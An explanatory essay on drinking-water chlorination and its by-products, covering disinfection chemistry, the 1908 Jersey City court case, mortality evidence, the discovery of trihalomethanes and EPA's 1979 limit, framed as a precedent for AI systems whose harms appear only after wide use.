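# Water chlorination and its by-products as a precedent for AI whose harms appear after wide use

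## Chlorine, its by-products and the question for AI

Chlorination is the addition of chlorine to water to kill or inactivate disease-causing microbes. Utilities in the United States have chlorinated drinking water since 1908, and by the early 1970s chlorine disinfected about 95 percent of the country's public supply. In American cities, the average death rate from typhoid, which people commonly caught from contaminated water, fell from 58 per 100,000 in the 1880s to 0.67 by 1938. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in its *Stage 2 Disinfectants and Disinfection Byproducts Rule* (2006), attributes most of that fall to better treatment of drinking water, of which chlorine was a large part.

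Chlorine also reacts with other substances in the water to form new chemicals, called disinfection by-products. Chemists first reported them in drinking water in 1974, after more than sixty years of chlorination. Several of them cause cancer in laboratory animals, and studies of human populations have repeatedly found slightly more cancer, especially bladder cancer, among people who drink chlorinated water. Scientists still disagree about whether the by-products cause those cancers. If they do, a treatment that prevents deaths this year adds a small risk of cancer decades from now. By EPA's count, more than 260 million Americans were drinking disinfected water in 2006. The problem is hard mainly because most of the conditions that make chlorine work also produce the by-products.

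### How chlorine disinfects

Chlorine gas reacts with water to form hypochlorous acid (HOCl), and some of the acid then splits into a hydrogen ion and a hypochlorite ion (OCl⁻):

Cl₂ + H₂O ⇌ HOCl + H⁺ + Cl⁻

HOCl ⇌ H⁺ + OCl⁻

Engineers call hypochlorous acid and the hypochlorite ion together "free chlorine". The acid is a much better disinfectant than the ion. Utilities treat most drinking water at between pH 7 and pH 8. As pH rises through this range, the balance shifts towards the ion, so a given dose disinfects less effectively in more alkaline water.

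Part of the reason is that hypochlorous acid carries no charge, so it diffuses easily through the wall and membrane of a bacterium, as *Surviving Reactive Chlorine Stress* explains. It then reacts with proteins, including those that supply the cell with energy, causing them to break up or clump together. In viruses, free chlorine damages the proteins and sometimes the genome as well. Biologists have not settled which injury kills the cell. One common account, the "multiple hit" idea, is that many kinds of damage together kill it. Engineers can work without the answer because they use measured kill rates.

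Those rates depend on how much chlorine is present and for how long. Raw water contains organic matter, ammonia and suspended particles that consume chlorine before it can act on microbes. This loss is the "chlorine demand", and only a dose larger than the demand leaves free chlorine to disinfect. The usual measure of exposure is the one that the Drinking Water Inspectorate's *How to ensure sufficient disinfection* gives for British utilities:

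Ct = C × t

Here C is the concentration of disinfectant in milligrams per litre at the end of the contact period, and t is the time in minutes. Microbes differ enormously in the Ct they can survive. The National Academies' *Disinfection Methods and Efficacy* collects experiments with free chlorine at 5 °C and pH 6, each of which measured what it took to inactivate 99 percent of the microbes:

| Microbe | Free chlorine (mg/L) | Time (minutes) | Ct |
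|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* (a gut bacterium) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Poliovirus 1 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| *Giardia* cysts (a gut parasite) | 2.0 | 40 | 80 |
| *Giardia* cysts | 8.0 | 9 | 72 |

The product is useful because it lets an operator trade dose against time. In the two *Giardia* rows, four times as much chlorine had the same effect in roughly a quarter of the time. The World Health Organization recommends at least 0.5 milligrams of free chlorine per litre after 30 minutes' contact, which gives a Ct of 15. That is ample for *E. coli* and poliovirus but much too little for *Giardia* cysts in cold water, which is one reason utilities filter water as well as chlorinate it.

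Water can pick up microbes after it leaves the plant, from a broken main for example, so utilities leave some disinfectant, called the residual, in the water as it enters the pipes. The World Health Organization's minimum residual at the point of delivery is 0.2 milligrams of free chlorine per litre. Ozone is a stronger disinfectant than chlorine, but it has a half-life in water of only 10 to 30 minutes and leaves no residual, so a plant that relies on it usually has to add a second chemical. Chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia, disinfects weakly but lasts a long time in the pipes, and it forms fewer of the by-products that regulators measure.

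### How the by-products form

Singer (1993), in *Trihalomethanes and Other By-Products Formed by Chlorination of Drinking Water*, gives the reaction in its most general form:

chlorine + natural organic material → chloroform + other trihalomethanes + other by-products

The precursors are organic material, mostly humic substances left by dead plants and microorganisms, which are more abundant in rivers and reservoirs than in groundwater. If the water also contains bromide, chlorine converts it into a reactive form of bromine, which combines with the same precursors. The reactions with chlorine and bromine produce four similar compounds, the trihalomethanes (THMs). Chloroform (CHCl₃) contains chlorine but no bromine, bromoform (CHBr₃) contains bromine but no chlorine, and the other two contain both. "Total THMs" is the sum of the four. The haloacetic acids are the second main group of by-products.

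The by-products occur in small quantities. A survey of 35 American utilities in 1988 and 1989 found medians of 36 micrograms (millionths of a gram) of total THMs per litre and 17 of haloacetic acids. But there are many of them, and *Chlorination disinfection by-products, public health risk tradeoffs and me* (2009) puts the number reported in drinking water at more than 600. When Singer wrote, all the compounds that chemists had measured accounted for only about half of the chlorine and bromine that had become attached to organic matter. Nobody knew which compounds contained the other half, or what those compounds did to people.

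More precursor, more chlorine, longer contact and warmer water all tend to raise the yield. Scarlat, Modrogan and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Some Physicochemical Parameters of Surface Waters on the Formation of Trihalomethanes*, followed a Romanian plant that draws on the Argeș River for two years and fitted an equation to the results, with THMs in micrograms per litre:

THMs = 2.27 + 22.57 × organic carbon (mg/L) + 12.76 × chlorine dose (mg/L) + 0.03 × temperature (°C)

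Each extra milligram of organic carbon per litre was thus associated with about 23 more micrograms of THMs, and each extra milligram of disinfectant with about 13. An extra degree of warmth made almost no difference by itself. THMs still peaked in summer, at more than 90 micrograms per litre in July 2022, because the river held more organic matter and the operators added more disinfectant. Since all three factors rise together in the warm months, a regression on a single plant cannot cleanly separate their effects, and the temperature coefficient is probably the least reliable. *Climatic, Geographic and Operational Determinants of Trihalomethanes (THMs) in Drinking Water Systems* reports that in Scottish waterworks, monthly temperature alone statistically accounted for about two thirds of the variation in monthly THMs in treated water.

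Reaction time matters most after the water leaves the plant. The residual chlorine keeps reacting in the pipes, so customers at the far end of the network or on a dead-end main tend to get the highest levels of by-products.

An operator can reduce by-products by adding less chlorine or shortening the contact time, but either step lowers the Ct, and with it the margin against microbes. Removing organic matter first avoids this trade-off, because organic matter feeds the by-product reaction and also uses up chlorine that would otherwise disinfect. A plant that settles and filters it out before adding chlorine needs a smaller dose to kill as many microbes and leaves less material to form by-products.

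### Microbial risk and cancer risk

A person who drinks water contaminated with cholera or typhoid bacteria may fall ill within days or weeks, often at the same time as neighbours on the same supply. Investigators can trace and count the cases and test the water. The National Academies' figures show 261 outbreaks from drinking water in the United States from 1978 to 1984, with 71,709 cases. Even this record is incomplete, because nobody could identify the agent in nine of the 26 outbreaks of 1984.

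Cancer from by-products would be a latent harm, one that appears long after exposure or only in statistics on many people. A bladder tumour in someone who drank chlorinated water for forty years looks like any other bladder tumour, and no doctor can say that chlorine caused it. Researchers have to compare large groups with more and less exposure, and the groups are seldom alike in other ways. NCCEH's *Chlorination Disinfection By-Products in Drinking Water*, a review from a Canadian public-health centre, notes that in many of these studies the highly exposed people drink treated river or lake water, while the others drink groundwater with little or no disinfectant. Any other difference between such places can be mistaken for an effect of chlorine. Animal experiments avoid this problem, but the animals receive doses far above anything in tap water, so researchers have to use a model to estimate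 the effect at human exposures. In 2006 EPA said that the research indicated a potential association with bladder cancer but did not allow the agency to conclude that the link was causal.

A harm that is hard to measure can still be large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that by-products gave each of 260 million people an extra lifetime cancer risk of one in 100,000. That would cause 2,600 cancers over some seventy years, or fewer than 40 a year nationwide, too few for any study to detect. At a risk of one in 1,000, the by-products would cause about 3,700 cancers a year, which is a serious toll, but nobody could tell which patients' cancers they had caused.

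The benefit of chlorine is partly statistical too. The outbreak figures above come from a country that already disinfects its water, and the people chlorine saved from typhoid are as anonymous as those its by-products may have harmed. But the fall in typhoid was enormous and followed within a few decades, while the cancer signal is faint. In the Los Angeles Times (1992), EPA toxicologist Jennifer Orme contrasted the "known" risk of disease from undisinfected water with the "theoretical" risk of cancer from chlorinated water. That seems a fair account of the evidence, though it leaves open how much a regulator should spend on a theoretical risk.

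### Limits, goals and surrogates

EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* define two numbers for contaminants, a health goal and a legal limit. The health goal (in US law the "maximum contaminant level goal") is the level below which there is no known or expected risk to health, with a margin of safety. Utilities do not have to meet it. Regulators can enforce the legal limit (the "maximum contaminant level"), which EPA has to set as close to the goal as is feasible with the best available treatment, taking cost into account.

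A contaminant's legal limit can be far from its health goal. The health goals for bromoform and bromodichloromethane, two of the trihalomethanes (THMs), are zero, reflecting the assumption that any dose of a carcinogen adds some risk. The legal limits are 80 micrograms per litre for total THMs and 60 for five haloacetic acids combined, since no plant that chlorinates river water could reach zero. The statute also lets EPA set a limit other than the lowest feasible level if the treatment needed to reduce one contaminant would increase others or interfere with treatment that other rules require. EPA must then choose the level that minimises the overall risk.

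A surrogate is a substance that regulators measure and limit because it stands for a larger group that is harder to measure. EPA uses total THMs and the five haloacetic acids as surrogates for by-products as a whole, reasoning that when they fall, the other by-products of chlorination generally fall too. This inference depends on the link between the surrogate and the group, which a change in the treatment process can break. Ozone, for instance, converts bromide in the water into bromate, a probable human carcinogen that a test for THMs would not detect.

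### The risk-risk trade-off

A risk-risk trade-off is a choice in which reducing one risk increases another. Putnam and Graham (1993) described the water problem in these terms in *Chemicals Versus Microbials in Drinking Water*. Graham and Wiener (1995) then set out a general method for such choices in *Risk vs. Risk*, which includes a case-study chapter on drinking water. They call the risk that a policy aims to reduce the "target risk" and the risk that it creates or increases the "countervailing risk". In water, the labels depend on who is acting. For an engineer who adds chlorine, microbes are the target risk and cancer is the countervailing risk, while the reverse is true for a regulator who limits THMs.

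*Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) illustrates the method with car airbags. By 1997, passenger-side airbags in the United States had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. A weaker airbag would kill fewer children but also save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag that adjusted to the passenger could do better on both counts, which Wiener calls a "risk-superior" change. By the same reasoning, a utility that simply cuts its chlorine dose trades protection against microbes for protection against cancer, while one that removes precursors first may gain on both, though it must pay for better treatment works. Wiener thinks that institutions tend to neglect countervailing risks, partly because each agency is responsible for its own hazard and partly because looking for side-effects takes time and money. He still expects that regulation has, on the whole, done more good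 than harm.

Briggle observes in *Tradeoffs* that weighing one risk against another assumes that consequences decide the matter. Someone who believes it is wrong to endanger a life, whatever the benefit, will reject the comparison. This objection is weaker for drinking water than for many other hazards, because the people who bear the cancer risk are largely the same people whom chlorine protects from infection. It is stronger for people whose utility chose a cheaper method over one that would have given them the same protection with fewer by-products.

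### The question for AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar question about what developers, regulators and users should do when a useful system's side-effects show only after millions of people use it. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for advice after every quarrel at work. The advice is immediate and often sensible. If the habit slowly made people worse at settling quarrels themselves, the harm might show only in a comparison of many users, years after they started.

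## Jersey City, 1908: chlorination begins

Jersey City became the first American city to chlorinate its whole water supply because of a contract dispute. In 1899 it hired Patrick Flynn to build waterworks that would deliver "pure and wholesome" water, and the contract gave the city an option to buy the works for $7,595,000. Flynn passed the contract to the Jersey City Water Supply Company, which stored water from the Rockaway River in a large reservoir at Boonton, New Jersey, and began deliveries in May 1904. The city used the water but did not want to pay the full price, and in August 1905 it sued. Vice-Chancellor Stevens explained in *Mayor of Jersey City v. Flynn* that the city wanted the court to decide how much it owed for works that it believed did not meet the contract.

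Stevens ruled in May 1908 that the water was good for most of the year, but that two or three times a year it carried too many bacteria, some of them from sewage. His decree of June 4 deducted from the price the cost of sewers to keep out waste from the towns upstream. It also gave the company ninety days to propose "other plans or devices" that would keep the water pure. The company could therefore save a great deal of money by finding something cheaper than sewers.

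John Leal, a doctor who advised the company, and the engineer George Fuller chose chlorine. Fuller and his partners designed a plant at the Boonton dam that fed a solution of bleaching powder (chloride of lime) into the water as it left for the city. It began operating on September 26, 1908. One partner, George Johnson, had just tried the same chemical on filtered water at the Chicago stockyards.

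The water company described its plan to the court on September 3, 1908, three weeks before the plant started, according to the papers in the New Jersey Court of Errors and Appeals' *Mayor and Aldermen of Jersey City v. Jersey City Water Supply Company* (1918). *How one man poisoned a city's water supply*, a popular history, is therefore a little too strong in describing Leal as acting in almost complete secrecy, without official permission and without time for a pilot study. But the company described the method as sterilisation by "oxygen liberated in an active state", and the passage that the city later quoted from this petition mentions neither chlorine nor bleach. Nobody asked the city's residents, who numbered more than 200,000.

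IARC's *Chlorinated Drinking-Water* (1991), a review by the World Health Organization's cancer agency, lists earlier uses of chlorination in Europe, including the disinfection of a water main at Maidstone, England, after a typhoid outbreak in 1897 and regular treatment at Lincoln from 1905, also after typhoid. Jersey City's supply was much larger, at about 40 million gallons a day, and the city's lawsuit led a court to examine the method.

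### What the court heard

The court appointed a former chancellor, William Magie, to take evidence on whether the device worked, and the testimony ran to about 3,000 pages. The company had a strong case that the device reduced bacteria. Mason (1909), in *The Purification of Water Supplies by the Use of Hypochlorites*, published the daily bacterial counts for December 1908, which averaged 559 in the raw water and 2.7 in the treated water. Mason had opposed disinfecting water with bleach, but he now wrote that he and the other opponents had to change their position. According to Race (1918), in *Chlorination of Water*, the plant began with 1.4 milligrams of available chlorine per litre and was using only 0.2 by April 1909.

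The evidence on safety was thinner. Johnson (1913), who was a designer of the plant and hardly neutral, describes it in *The Purification of Public Water Supplies*. G. A. Hulett, a Princeton professor, had looked for "free chlorine" in the treated water and found none. The witnesses used the term for chlorine itself, not for hypochlorous acid as engineers do now. Hulett said there might in theory be 6.4 parts per trillion. Someone then calculated that an adult would have to drink more than 2.5 million gallons to get the dose that doctors sometimes gave typhoid patients. Johnson adds that opponents of the process had tried and failed to find a toxicologist who would call it poisonous.

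Leal told the court where the chlorine went. Race quotes his testimony and sets out the reactions. Carbonic acid in the water turns the calcium hypochlorite in the bleach into hypochlorous acid, which gives up its oxygen to organic matter and leaves hydrochloric acid. The hydrochloric acid then combines with calcium. Added together, the steps come to:

Ca(OCl)₂ → CaCl₂ + O₂

On Leal's account, oxygen did all the disinfecting and the chlorine ended up as calcium chloride, a harmless salt, which would have left no chlorine to combine with organic matter and form by-products. Earle Phelps, another witness, suggested that hypochlorites were themselves toxic to microbes, but he had little evidence and most people accepted Leal's version. By 1918 Race had experimental results that the oxygen theory could not explain.

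The city filed its objections to Magie's findings in May 1910. It argued that the bleach did not kill spore-forming bacteria, left the filth in the water, and depended on the skill and care of the men who ran the plant. It also argued that the bleach, chloride of lime, was a poison, and that adding it to drinking water was an experiment whose effects over a series of years were "unknown and now unknowable".

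Magie had found that the device destroyed the dangerous germs and left "no deleterious substances in the water", apart from a negligible increase in hardness. The court confirmed his report in November 1910, and the appeal court upheld that decision in July 1911. The city took over the works, including the chlorination plant, that October.

Jersey City was back in court in 1918, asking again for the cost of sewers, and this time Johnson and Fuller gave evidence on its side. Both swore that they would not have testified as they did in 1909 if they had known what they had since learned. Johnson said that chlorine missed bacteria inside suspended particles and worked badly in cold water. Operators also could not tell the right dose in time, because a bacterial test took some 60 hours and people had drunk the water by then. The company's experts disputed much of this. Its lawyers argued that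 the only question in 1910 had been whether the water was pure as far as anyone could then determine, and that later knowledge was no ground for reopening the case. Stevens dismissed the petition that October, holding that the claim for money had come too late, and the city appealed. Johnson and Fuller's new doubts were about germs that survived the chlorine, and neither suggested that the chlorine had made anything harmful.

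### What nobody tested

Before the court approved the process, chemists and engineers had measured bacteria, hardness and leftover chlorine, and had found roughly how much bleach people could taste. At Lincoln, Alexander Houston had hung a cage of goldfish in the treated water to see whether it harmed them. These tests could reveal only quick effects. When Leal and Johnson testified in the spring of 1909, Jersey City had been drinking chlorinated water for about half a year and Lincoln for about four years, too short a time for a cancer that takes decades to develop to show up in either place.

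At least some water chemists knew that chlorine could react with organic matter to form new compounds. Lincoln's customers complained of a mawkish taste, which people at the time attributed to the chemical acting on organic impurities, and Johnson warned that overdosed water could taste of iodoform or carbolic acid. The chemists considered this a nuisance to avoid by careful dosing. Johnson also wrote that the process had "a total absence of poisonous features", including in anything the chemical broke down into. Hulett's search for leftover chlorine could not support that claim.

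Chemists in 1908 would have found it very hard to detect trihalomethanes in chlorinated water. These compounds are mixed with a far greater weight of other organic matter, so a chemist has to separate the volatile compounds from one another and identify each from a minute trace. The gas chromatograph, which made this practical, dates from the 1950s. Even a chemist who had found chloroform, a trihalomethane, in tap water in 1908 might not have worried, since surgeons were giving patients far larger amounts of it as an anaesthetic.

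The city's objection was therefore correct, but it gave the court nothing to act on. Nobody could have said what to look for, and the court would have had to wait until the 1970s for an answer. The city also had several million dollars at stake, which must have made its concern for the long term easier to discount. It would have been more useful for the city to ask that someone keep checking. The decrees did let either side come back to court, but only for orders needed to carry them out, and the 1918 dispute was partly about whether that covered new knowledge.

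### How fast it spread

Other cities began chlorinating before the appeals were finished. Race estimates that North America chlorinated more than 800 million gallons of water a day in 1911, about twenty times Jersey City's supply. Users by then included New York, Philadelphia, Cincinnati, Montreal and Toronto. By 1918 the figure was over 3,000 million gallons a day, in more than 1,000 cities and towns. IARC partly credits the Jersey City litigation for this spread, because it overcame objections that chlorine was ineffective, hazardous or undesirable.

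Price must have mattered at least as much. Johnson estimated the full cost of rapid sand filtration at about $6 per million gallons. Bleaching powder cost less than two cents a pound, and most supplies needed between 5 and 15 pounds per million gallons, so the chemical cost less than 30 cents per million gallons. A city could start within weeks without building filters, and some did so during an epidemic. *Chloride of Lime in Sanitation*, an early handbook, records that Council Bluffs, Iowa, started treatment in April 1910 during a serious typhoid outbreak and reported no cases in May. Such reports were persuasive, although outbreaks also end without chlorine.

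### Deaths prevented in American cities

Typhoid indisputably declined after 1900, but the decline is a poor measure of chlorine's effect because many cities had begun to filter their water first. Albany, New York, opened its filters in 1899. In Johnson's figures, its typhoid death rate fell from 90 per 100,000 in the ten years before to 21 in the ten years after, and chlorine had no part in most of that decline.

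The best-known attempt to measure how filtration and chlorination affected deaths from all causes is *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*, by the economists Cutler and Miller (2005). Major American cities adopted these methods in different years, so Cutler and Miller compared how fast deaths fell in a city just after it adopted one with how fast they fell over the same years in cities that had not yet adopted it. The difference is a good estimate of the method's effect only if the timing of adoption was unrelated to other changes that were also reducing deaths.

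Cutler and Miller concluded that clean water accounted for nearly half of the fall in total mortality in these cities, three-quarters of the fall in infant mortality and nearly two-thirds of the fall in child mortality. According to the Population Reference Bureau's (PRB) summary of the work, urban death rates fell by about 30 percent between 1900 and 1940, so clean water would have cut them by roughly 15 percent. Cutler and Miller estimated that the benefits were more than 23 times the cost. All these figures are for filtration and chlorination combined, so they are not estimates of the effect of chlorine alone.

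The estimates have also not held up well. Cutler and Miller published an *Erratum* because they had calculated the shares wrongly from regressions on the logarithm of mortality. Anderson, Charles and Rees found more serious problems when they went back to the original death records. In a 2019 brief for the Cato Institute, they reported that 79 of the 410 infant mortality counts contained transcription errors. Correcting several of these errors cut the estimated effect of filtration by two-thirds.

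Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022) then ran their own analysis in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality*. They studied 25 cities from 1900 to 1940 and added sewage treatment and rules on the bacteria in milk. Filtration was associated with a fall of 11 to 12 percent in infant mortality. None of the other measures, including chlorination, appeared to have contributed to the decline. Cutler and Miller replied in the same journal. According to the rejoinder by Anderson, Charles and Rees, Cutler and Miller acknowledged the transcription errors and examined how much the errors affected their results.

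Anderson and colleagues are clearly right about the data, but the size of the effect is less settled. In the 1880s the urban death rate from all causes was roughly 1,700 per 100,000 or higher, against 58 for typhoid, so eliminating typhoid would have reduced total mortality by about 3 percent. For clean water to have reduced it by anything like 15 percent, it must also have prevented many deaths that nobody recorded as typhoid. In 1904 the engineer Allen Hazen argued from city statistics that for each typhoid death avoided by better water, two or three people escaped death from other causes. With his multiplier, the reduction becomes 10 to 14 percent, not far from Cutler and Miller's figure. Hazen admitted that he could not easily explain the connection, and the newer analysis gives less reason to believe in a multiplier that large.

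The study found no effect for chlorination, but with 25 cities it could easily have missed an effect of a few percent on total deaths, or a large effect on typhoid alone. Filters of the period already removed 98 or 99 percent of bacteria, so chlorine could add only a little in cities that had them. Chlorination also spread so quickly that for much of the period few large unchlorinated cities were left for comparison. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that chlorine by itself caused a large part of the fall in American urban mortality.

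### Trials in poorer countries

Researchers can now assign treated water at random, which nobody did in 1908. In *Water Treatment And Child Mortality*, Kremer, Luby and colleagues pooled trials from low- and middle-income countries that tested chlorine and other ways of making water safe. Co-author Witold Więcek explains in a 2023 account of the same title that they found 53 trials but could use only 15, covering about 25,000 children. Most of the trials had been too small to study deaths, so the investigators had often not collected or kept data on them.

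In those 15 trials, treatment reduced the odds of a child's dying from any cause by 30 percent (95 percent interval 7 to 51 percent). Results varied widely from place to place. Allowing for that variation, Kremer and colleagues expect a new study to find a reduction of 23 percent. They estimate that chlorine programmes cost between $28 and $72 for each year of healthy life saved, which makes them among the cheapest health measures known.

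The pooled figure may be too high because 38 trials are missing from it, and investigators may have been more likely to keep and report deaths when the difference looked impressive. Individual trials record so few deaths that their estimates are imprecise. *Water Treatment and Child Mortality* (Haushofer, Kremer and colleagues, 2021) reports that under-five mortality fell by 1.4 percentage points, or 63 percent, in rural Kenyan communities that received free chlorine solution for four years, with a 95 percent interval of 0.3 to 2.5 points. Since the death rate without chlorine was only about 2.2 percent, the interval runs from about a seventh of child deaths to more than all of them. The trial is good evidence that chlorine saved lives there, but it gives only a rough idea of how many.

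In 1991, Mexico began a programme that raised the share of its urban population with chlorinated water from 58 percent to over 90 percent within 18 months. Bhalotra, Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues (2021) studied the programme in *Urban Water Disinfection and Mortality Decline in Lower-Income Countries*. In a working version of the study, *Urban Water Disinfection and Mortality Decline*, they estimated that deaths of children from diarrhoeal disease fell by 37 to 48 percent. This estimate covers only one cause of death, so it is not comparable with the 30 percent for all causes in the trials. The programme was also not assigned at random, which leaves more room for other explanations.

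The gains were smaller where the pipes were old or sanitation was poor. Leaking pipes let germs back into treated water, and children without toilets nearby are exposed to the same germs in other ways. Bhalotra and colleagues calculate that the fall would have been 86 percent with good infrastructure everywhere.

### Chlorine compared with what?

There is good evidence that chlorine saves children's lives where people would otherwise drink contaminated water. A reasonable guess is that it reduces child deaths by about a quarter, although half that reduction would not be surprising. In a city that already filters water from a well-protected source, chlorine should save far fewer lives in an ordinary year, and nobody has measured how many.

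Jersey City was probably closer to the second case. Its reservoir held more than 200 days' supply, and Johnson reports that storage alone removed 99 percent of the bacteria on average. Chlorine was meant for the few bad periods each year. The sewers the city wanted would have dealt with some of the same danger, but at much greater cost. One of the company's experts pointed out in 1918 that sewage would still have entered the river at many other points.

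Chlorine also could not replace filtration when the water was dirty. In the cold January of 1918, the New Jersey towns of Montclair and Glen Ridge ran short of filtered river water and supplemented it with river water that had been chlorinated but not filtered. More than 2,000 people developed intestinal disorders, according to Johnson's affidavit in the papers of the New Jersey Court of Errors and Appeals.

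Households on the same water supply could have different alternatives to chlorination. A family with enough fuel and time could boil its water, so it had less to gain from chlorine at the waterworks. NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, a summary of Anderson's research, suggests that many Black families in American cities could not afford to boil theirs. The economic historian Werner Troesken found that bacteria in a city's water was associated with more deaths from waterborne disease among Black residents than among white residents.

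## Rotterdam and New Orleans, 1974: by-products found and limited

Rotterdam made its drinking water from the Rhine. As the river became more polluted, heavy chlorination became less effective and made the water taste worse. In the mid-1960s J. J. Rook, a chemist at the city's waterworks, began looking for the chemicals responsible for the taste, which led to the discovery of the by-products.

He used a gas chromatograph, which sends a mixture of vapours through a long tube packed with absorbent material. Each compound passes through at its own speed and appears on a chart as a peak at its own time. Rook took the rest of the method from the drinks trade, as he explained in *Headspace analyse in water* (1971). Chemists who tested wine, beer and cognac drew off the vapour above the liquid in a bottle, called the "headspace", and ran it through a chromatograph. Real cognac gives dozens of peaks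 and the synthetic Dutch version only a few, so the two are easy to tell apart.

River water gives off much less vapour than cognac, and Rook needed years to adapt the technique. When he injected the vapour directly, there was too little to detect. He then blew nitrogen through several litres of water and caught the vapours on activated carbon, but could not get them off again. Eventually he filled a ten-litre bottle, warmed it to 60 °C and drew off two litres to leave a partial vacuum, so that dissolved gases came out of the water. He threw away the first batch of gas, which was too dilute, and used what collected overnight. That second batch held only about 4 percent of the chloroform in the water, but it gave a clear peak.

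By 1971 Rook had matched one of his peaks to chloroform. He still described the method as a way to measure industrial solvents, since it was natural to assume that chloroform in Rhine water came from industry. He found the actual source by comparing the water before and after chlorination. His doctoral thesis, *Het ontstaan van trihalomethanen bij de behandeling van drinkwater met chloor* (1978), describes four large peaks, chloroform and the three other THMs, that appeared only in the treated water.

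Rook then looked for the source of the THMs. He tested the chlorine gas and found neither THMs nor measurable bromine. When Rotterdam later switched from the Rhine to the Meuse, the same four compounds appeared. Water from unpolluted ponds and lakes also formed chloroform when he chlorinated it. If the water held more than 0.1 milligrams of bromide per litre, it formed the bromine-containing THMs too. Industrial pollution was therefore not the cause. He also chlorinated peat extracts and solutions of commercial humic acid, and both produced chloroform. When he added bromide first, he got all four THMs.

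Rook also proposed how the chloroform forms. Humic material contains rings of carbon atoms, and some of these rings carry two hydroxyl (OH) groups with one carbon between them. He suggested that chlorine attaches twice to that middle carbon and the ring breaks open. More chlorine then attaches until the carbon at one end of the fragment holds three chlorine atoms, and this carbon splits off as chloroform.

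Three US EPA chemists, Bellar, Lichtenberg and Kroner, reported the same compounds in chlorinated drinking water in November 1974. They bubbled an inert gas through the sample, trapped the vapours it carried off, and then heated the trap to release them into a chromatograph. Rook had tried a similar method and abandoned it, but EPA later made this one, called "purge and trap", one of its two official tests for THMs. Singer places the chemists' discovery in New Orleans, although *The Formation of Volatile Halogenated Organic Compounds in Wastewater Chlorination* (Stone, 1977) lists a 1974 study of New Orleans water separately from theirs.

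Both groups succeeded because they had learned to concentrate the vapours before measuring them. The chromatograph was already about twenty years old. It shows only that something is present, so to identify most of the peaks with certainty, chemists also needed a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules up and weighs the fragments.

### Eighty cities, then 113

Congress passed the Safe Drinking Water Act in December 1974, largely because of concern about possible carcinogens in tap water. Until then, federal drinking-water standards had applied to only about 700 of an estimated 240,000 public systems, and they dealt mainly with microbes. EPA had already begun a survey of 80 utilities that chlorinated their water, chosen to represent a wide range of sources and treatments. Its chemists tested the water before and after treatment for the four THMs and two industrial solvents. EPA's *Preliminary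 Assessment of Suspected Carcinogens in Drinking Water* (1975), a report to Congress, gives the results:

| Compound | Utilities with it in raw water | Utilities with it in treated water | Median in treated water (µg/L) | Highest in treated water (µg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloroform | 49 | 80 | 21 | 311 |
| Bromodichloromethane | 7 | 78 | 6 | 116 |
| Dibromochloromethane | 1 | 72 | 1.2 | 110 |
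| Bromoform | 0 | 26 | not detected | 92 |
| Carbon tetrachloride (a solvent) | 4 | 10 | not detected | 3 |
| 1,2-Dichloroethane (a solvent) | 11 | 26 | not detected | 6 |

Many of the raw waters contained traces of chloroform, never more than 0.9 micrograms per litre except at one utility downstream of a factory that had already chlorinated the water. After treatment, all 80 waters contained chloroform. THM levels tended to be higher where the source water held more organic carbon, as expected from Rook's work.

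In a second survey, EPA sampled the water of 113 cities three times between 1975 and 1977. Chemists stopped the reaction in some samples by destroying the chlorine at once, and let the reaction run to completion in others. EPA's *National Interim Primary Drinking Water Regulations; Control of Trihalomethanes in Drinking Water* (1979), the rule that eventually limited THMs, reports averages of 120 and 100 micrograms per litre in the completed samples from the last two rounds. The highest was 780. Averaging the two kinds of sample gave 90 and 80, which EPA took as an estimate of the level at a typical customer's tap. The survey also showed that a considerable part of the THMs formed in the pipes, after the water had left the plant.

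### The chloroform test

In 1976 the National Cancer Institute (NCI) published the results of feeding chloroform to rats and mice. The rats developed kidney tumours and the mice liver tumours. The doses were very high, as is usual in such tests, because a small risk would be very unlikely to show up in a small group of animals.

EPA relied mainly on this experiment. The National Academy of Sciences had reviewed 13 early studies of cancer in people who drank chlorinated water and concluded that the risk was probably small. The studies could not separate the effects of THMs from those of smoking, diet, occupation or city life. EPA thought the human evidence was suggestive but doubted that epidemiology would ever settle the matter, so it estimated the human risk from the animal results.

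To justify this, the agency adopted four principles from the Academy's 1977 report. Results in animals apply to humans, with suitable qualifications. Testing at high doses is a valid way to find carcinogens. Regulators should estimate how large a risk is instead of dividing substances into safe and unsafe. No method exists for finding a threshold below which a long-term poison does no harm. The last principle mattered most for the limit, because without a threshold EPA could not choose a safe level and had to base the limit on something else.

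### The court's view of incomplete knowledge

EPA's first limits under the new act, issued in December 1975, covered no organic chemicals except some pesticides. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) sued for limits on more of them. The federal appeals court in Washington decided the case, *Environmental Defense Fund v. Costle*, on February 10, 1978, the day after EPA published its proposal for THMs.

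The judges held that Congress had wanted the early limits to cover every contaminant that might injure health, wherever feasible. Gaps in knowledge about health effects, and imperfect methods of measurement and treatment, "cannot serve as justification for delay in controlling contaminants that may be harmful". But the judges did not order EPA to set a limit. They accepted that the agency had some discretion and asked it to report on what it had learned since 1975. In July 1978, with EPA's proposal before them, they let the old rules stand. EDF could return to court if EPA did too little. The ruling cannot have caused the proposal, which EPA had already published, but it probably made it harder for the agency to retreat.

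The standard of proof had changed since Jersey City. In 1910 the court approved chlorination after its investigator found nothing harmful in the water and the city could not prove otherwise. Under the 1974 act, EPA had to show only that a contaminant "may" harm health and that utilities could feasibly reduce it.

### The 1979 limit

EPA's final rule, published on November 29, 1979, limited total THMs to 0.10 milligrams per litre. Each utility had to take at least four samples per treatment plant every three months and average the results over a year. A quarter of the samples had to come from places where the water had spent longest in the pipes.

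Because compliance depended on an average, a utility could comply while some of its customers drank water well over the limit. If three points on a network had 0.06, 0.08 and 0.08 milligrams of THMs per litre all year and a fourth had 0.16, the average would be 0.095 and the utility would comply. Several commenters objected to this. EPA replied that THMs were a lifetime risk, so short-term swings hardly mattered. That answers the objection to averaging over seasons but not to averaging across locations, since the same households are at the end of the pipe every year. EPA also said it would be unreasonable to demand control at every tap so soon.

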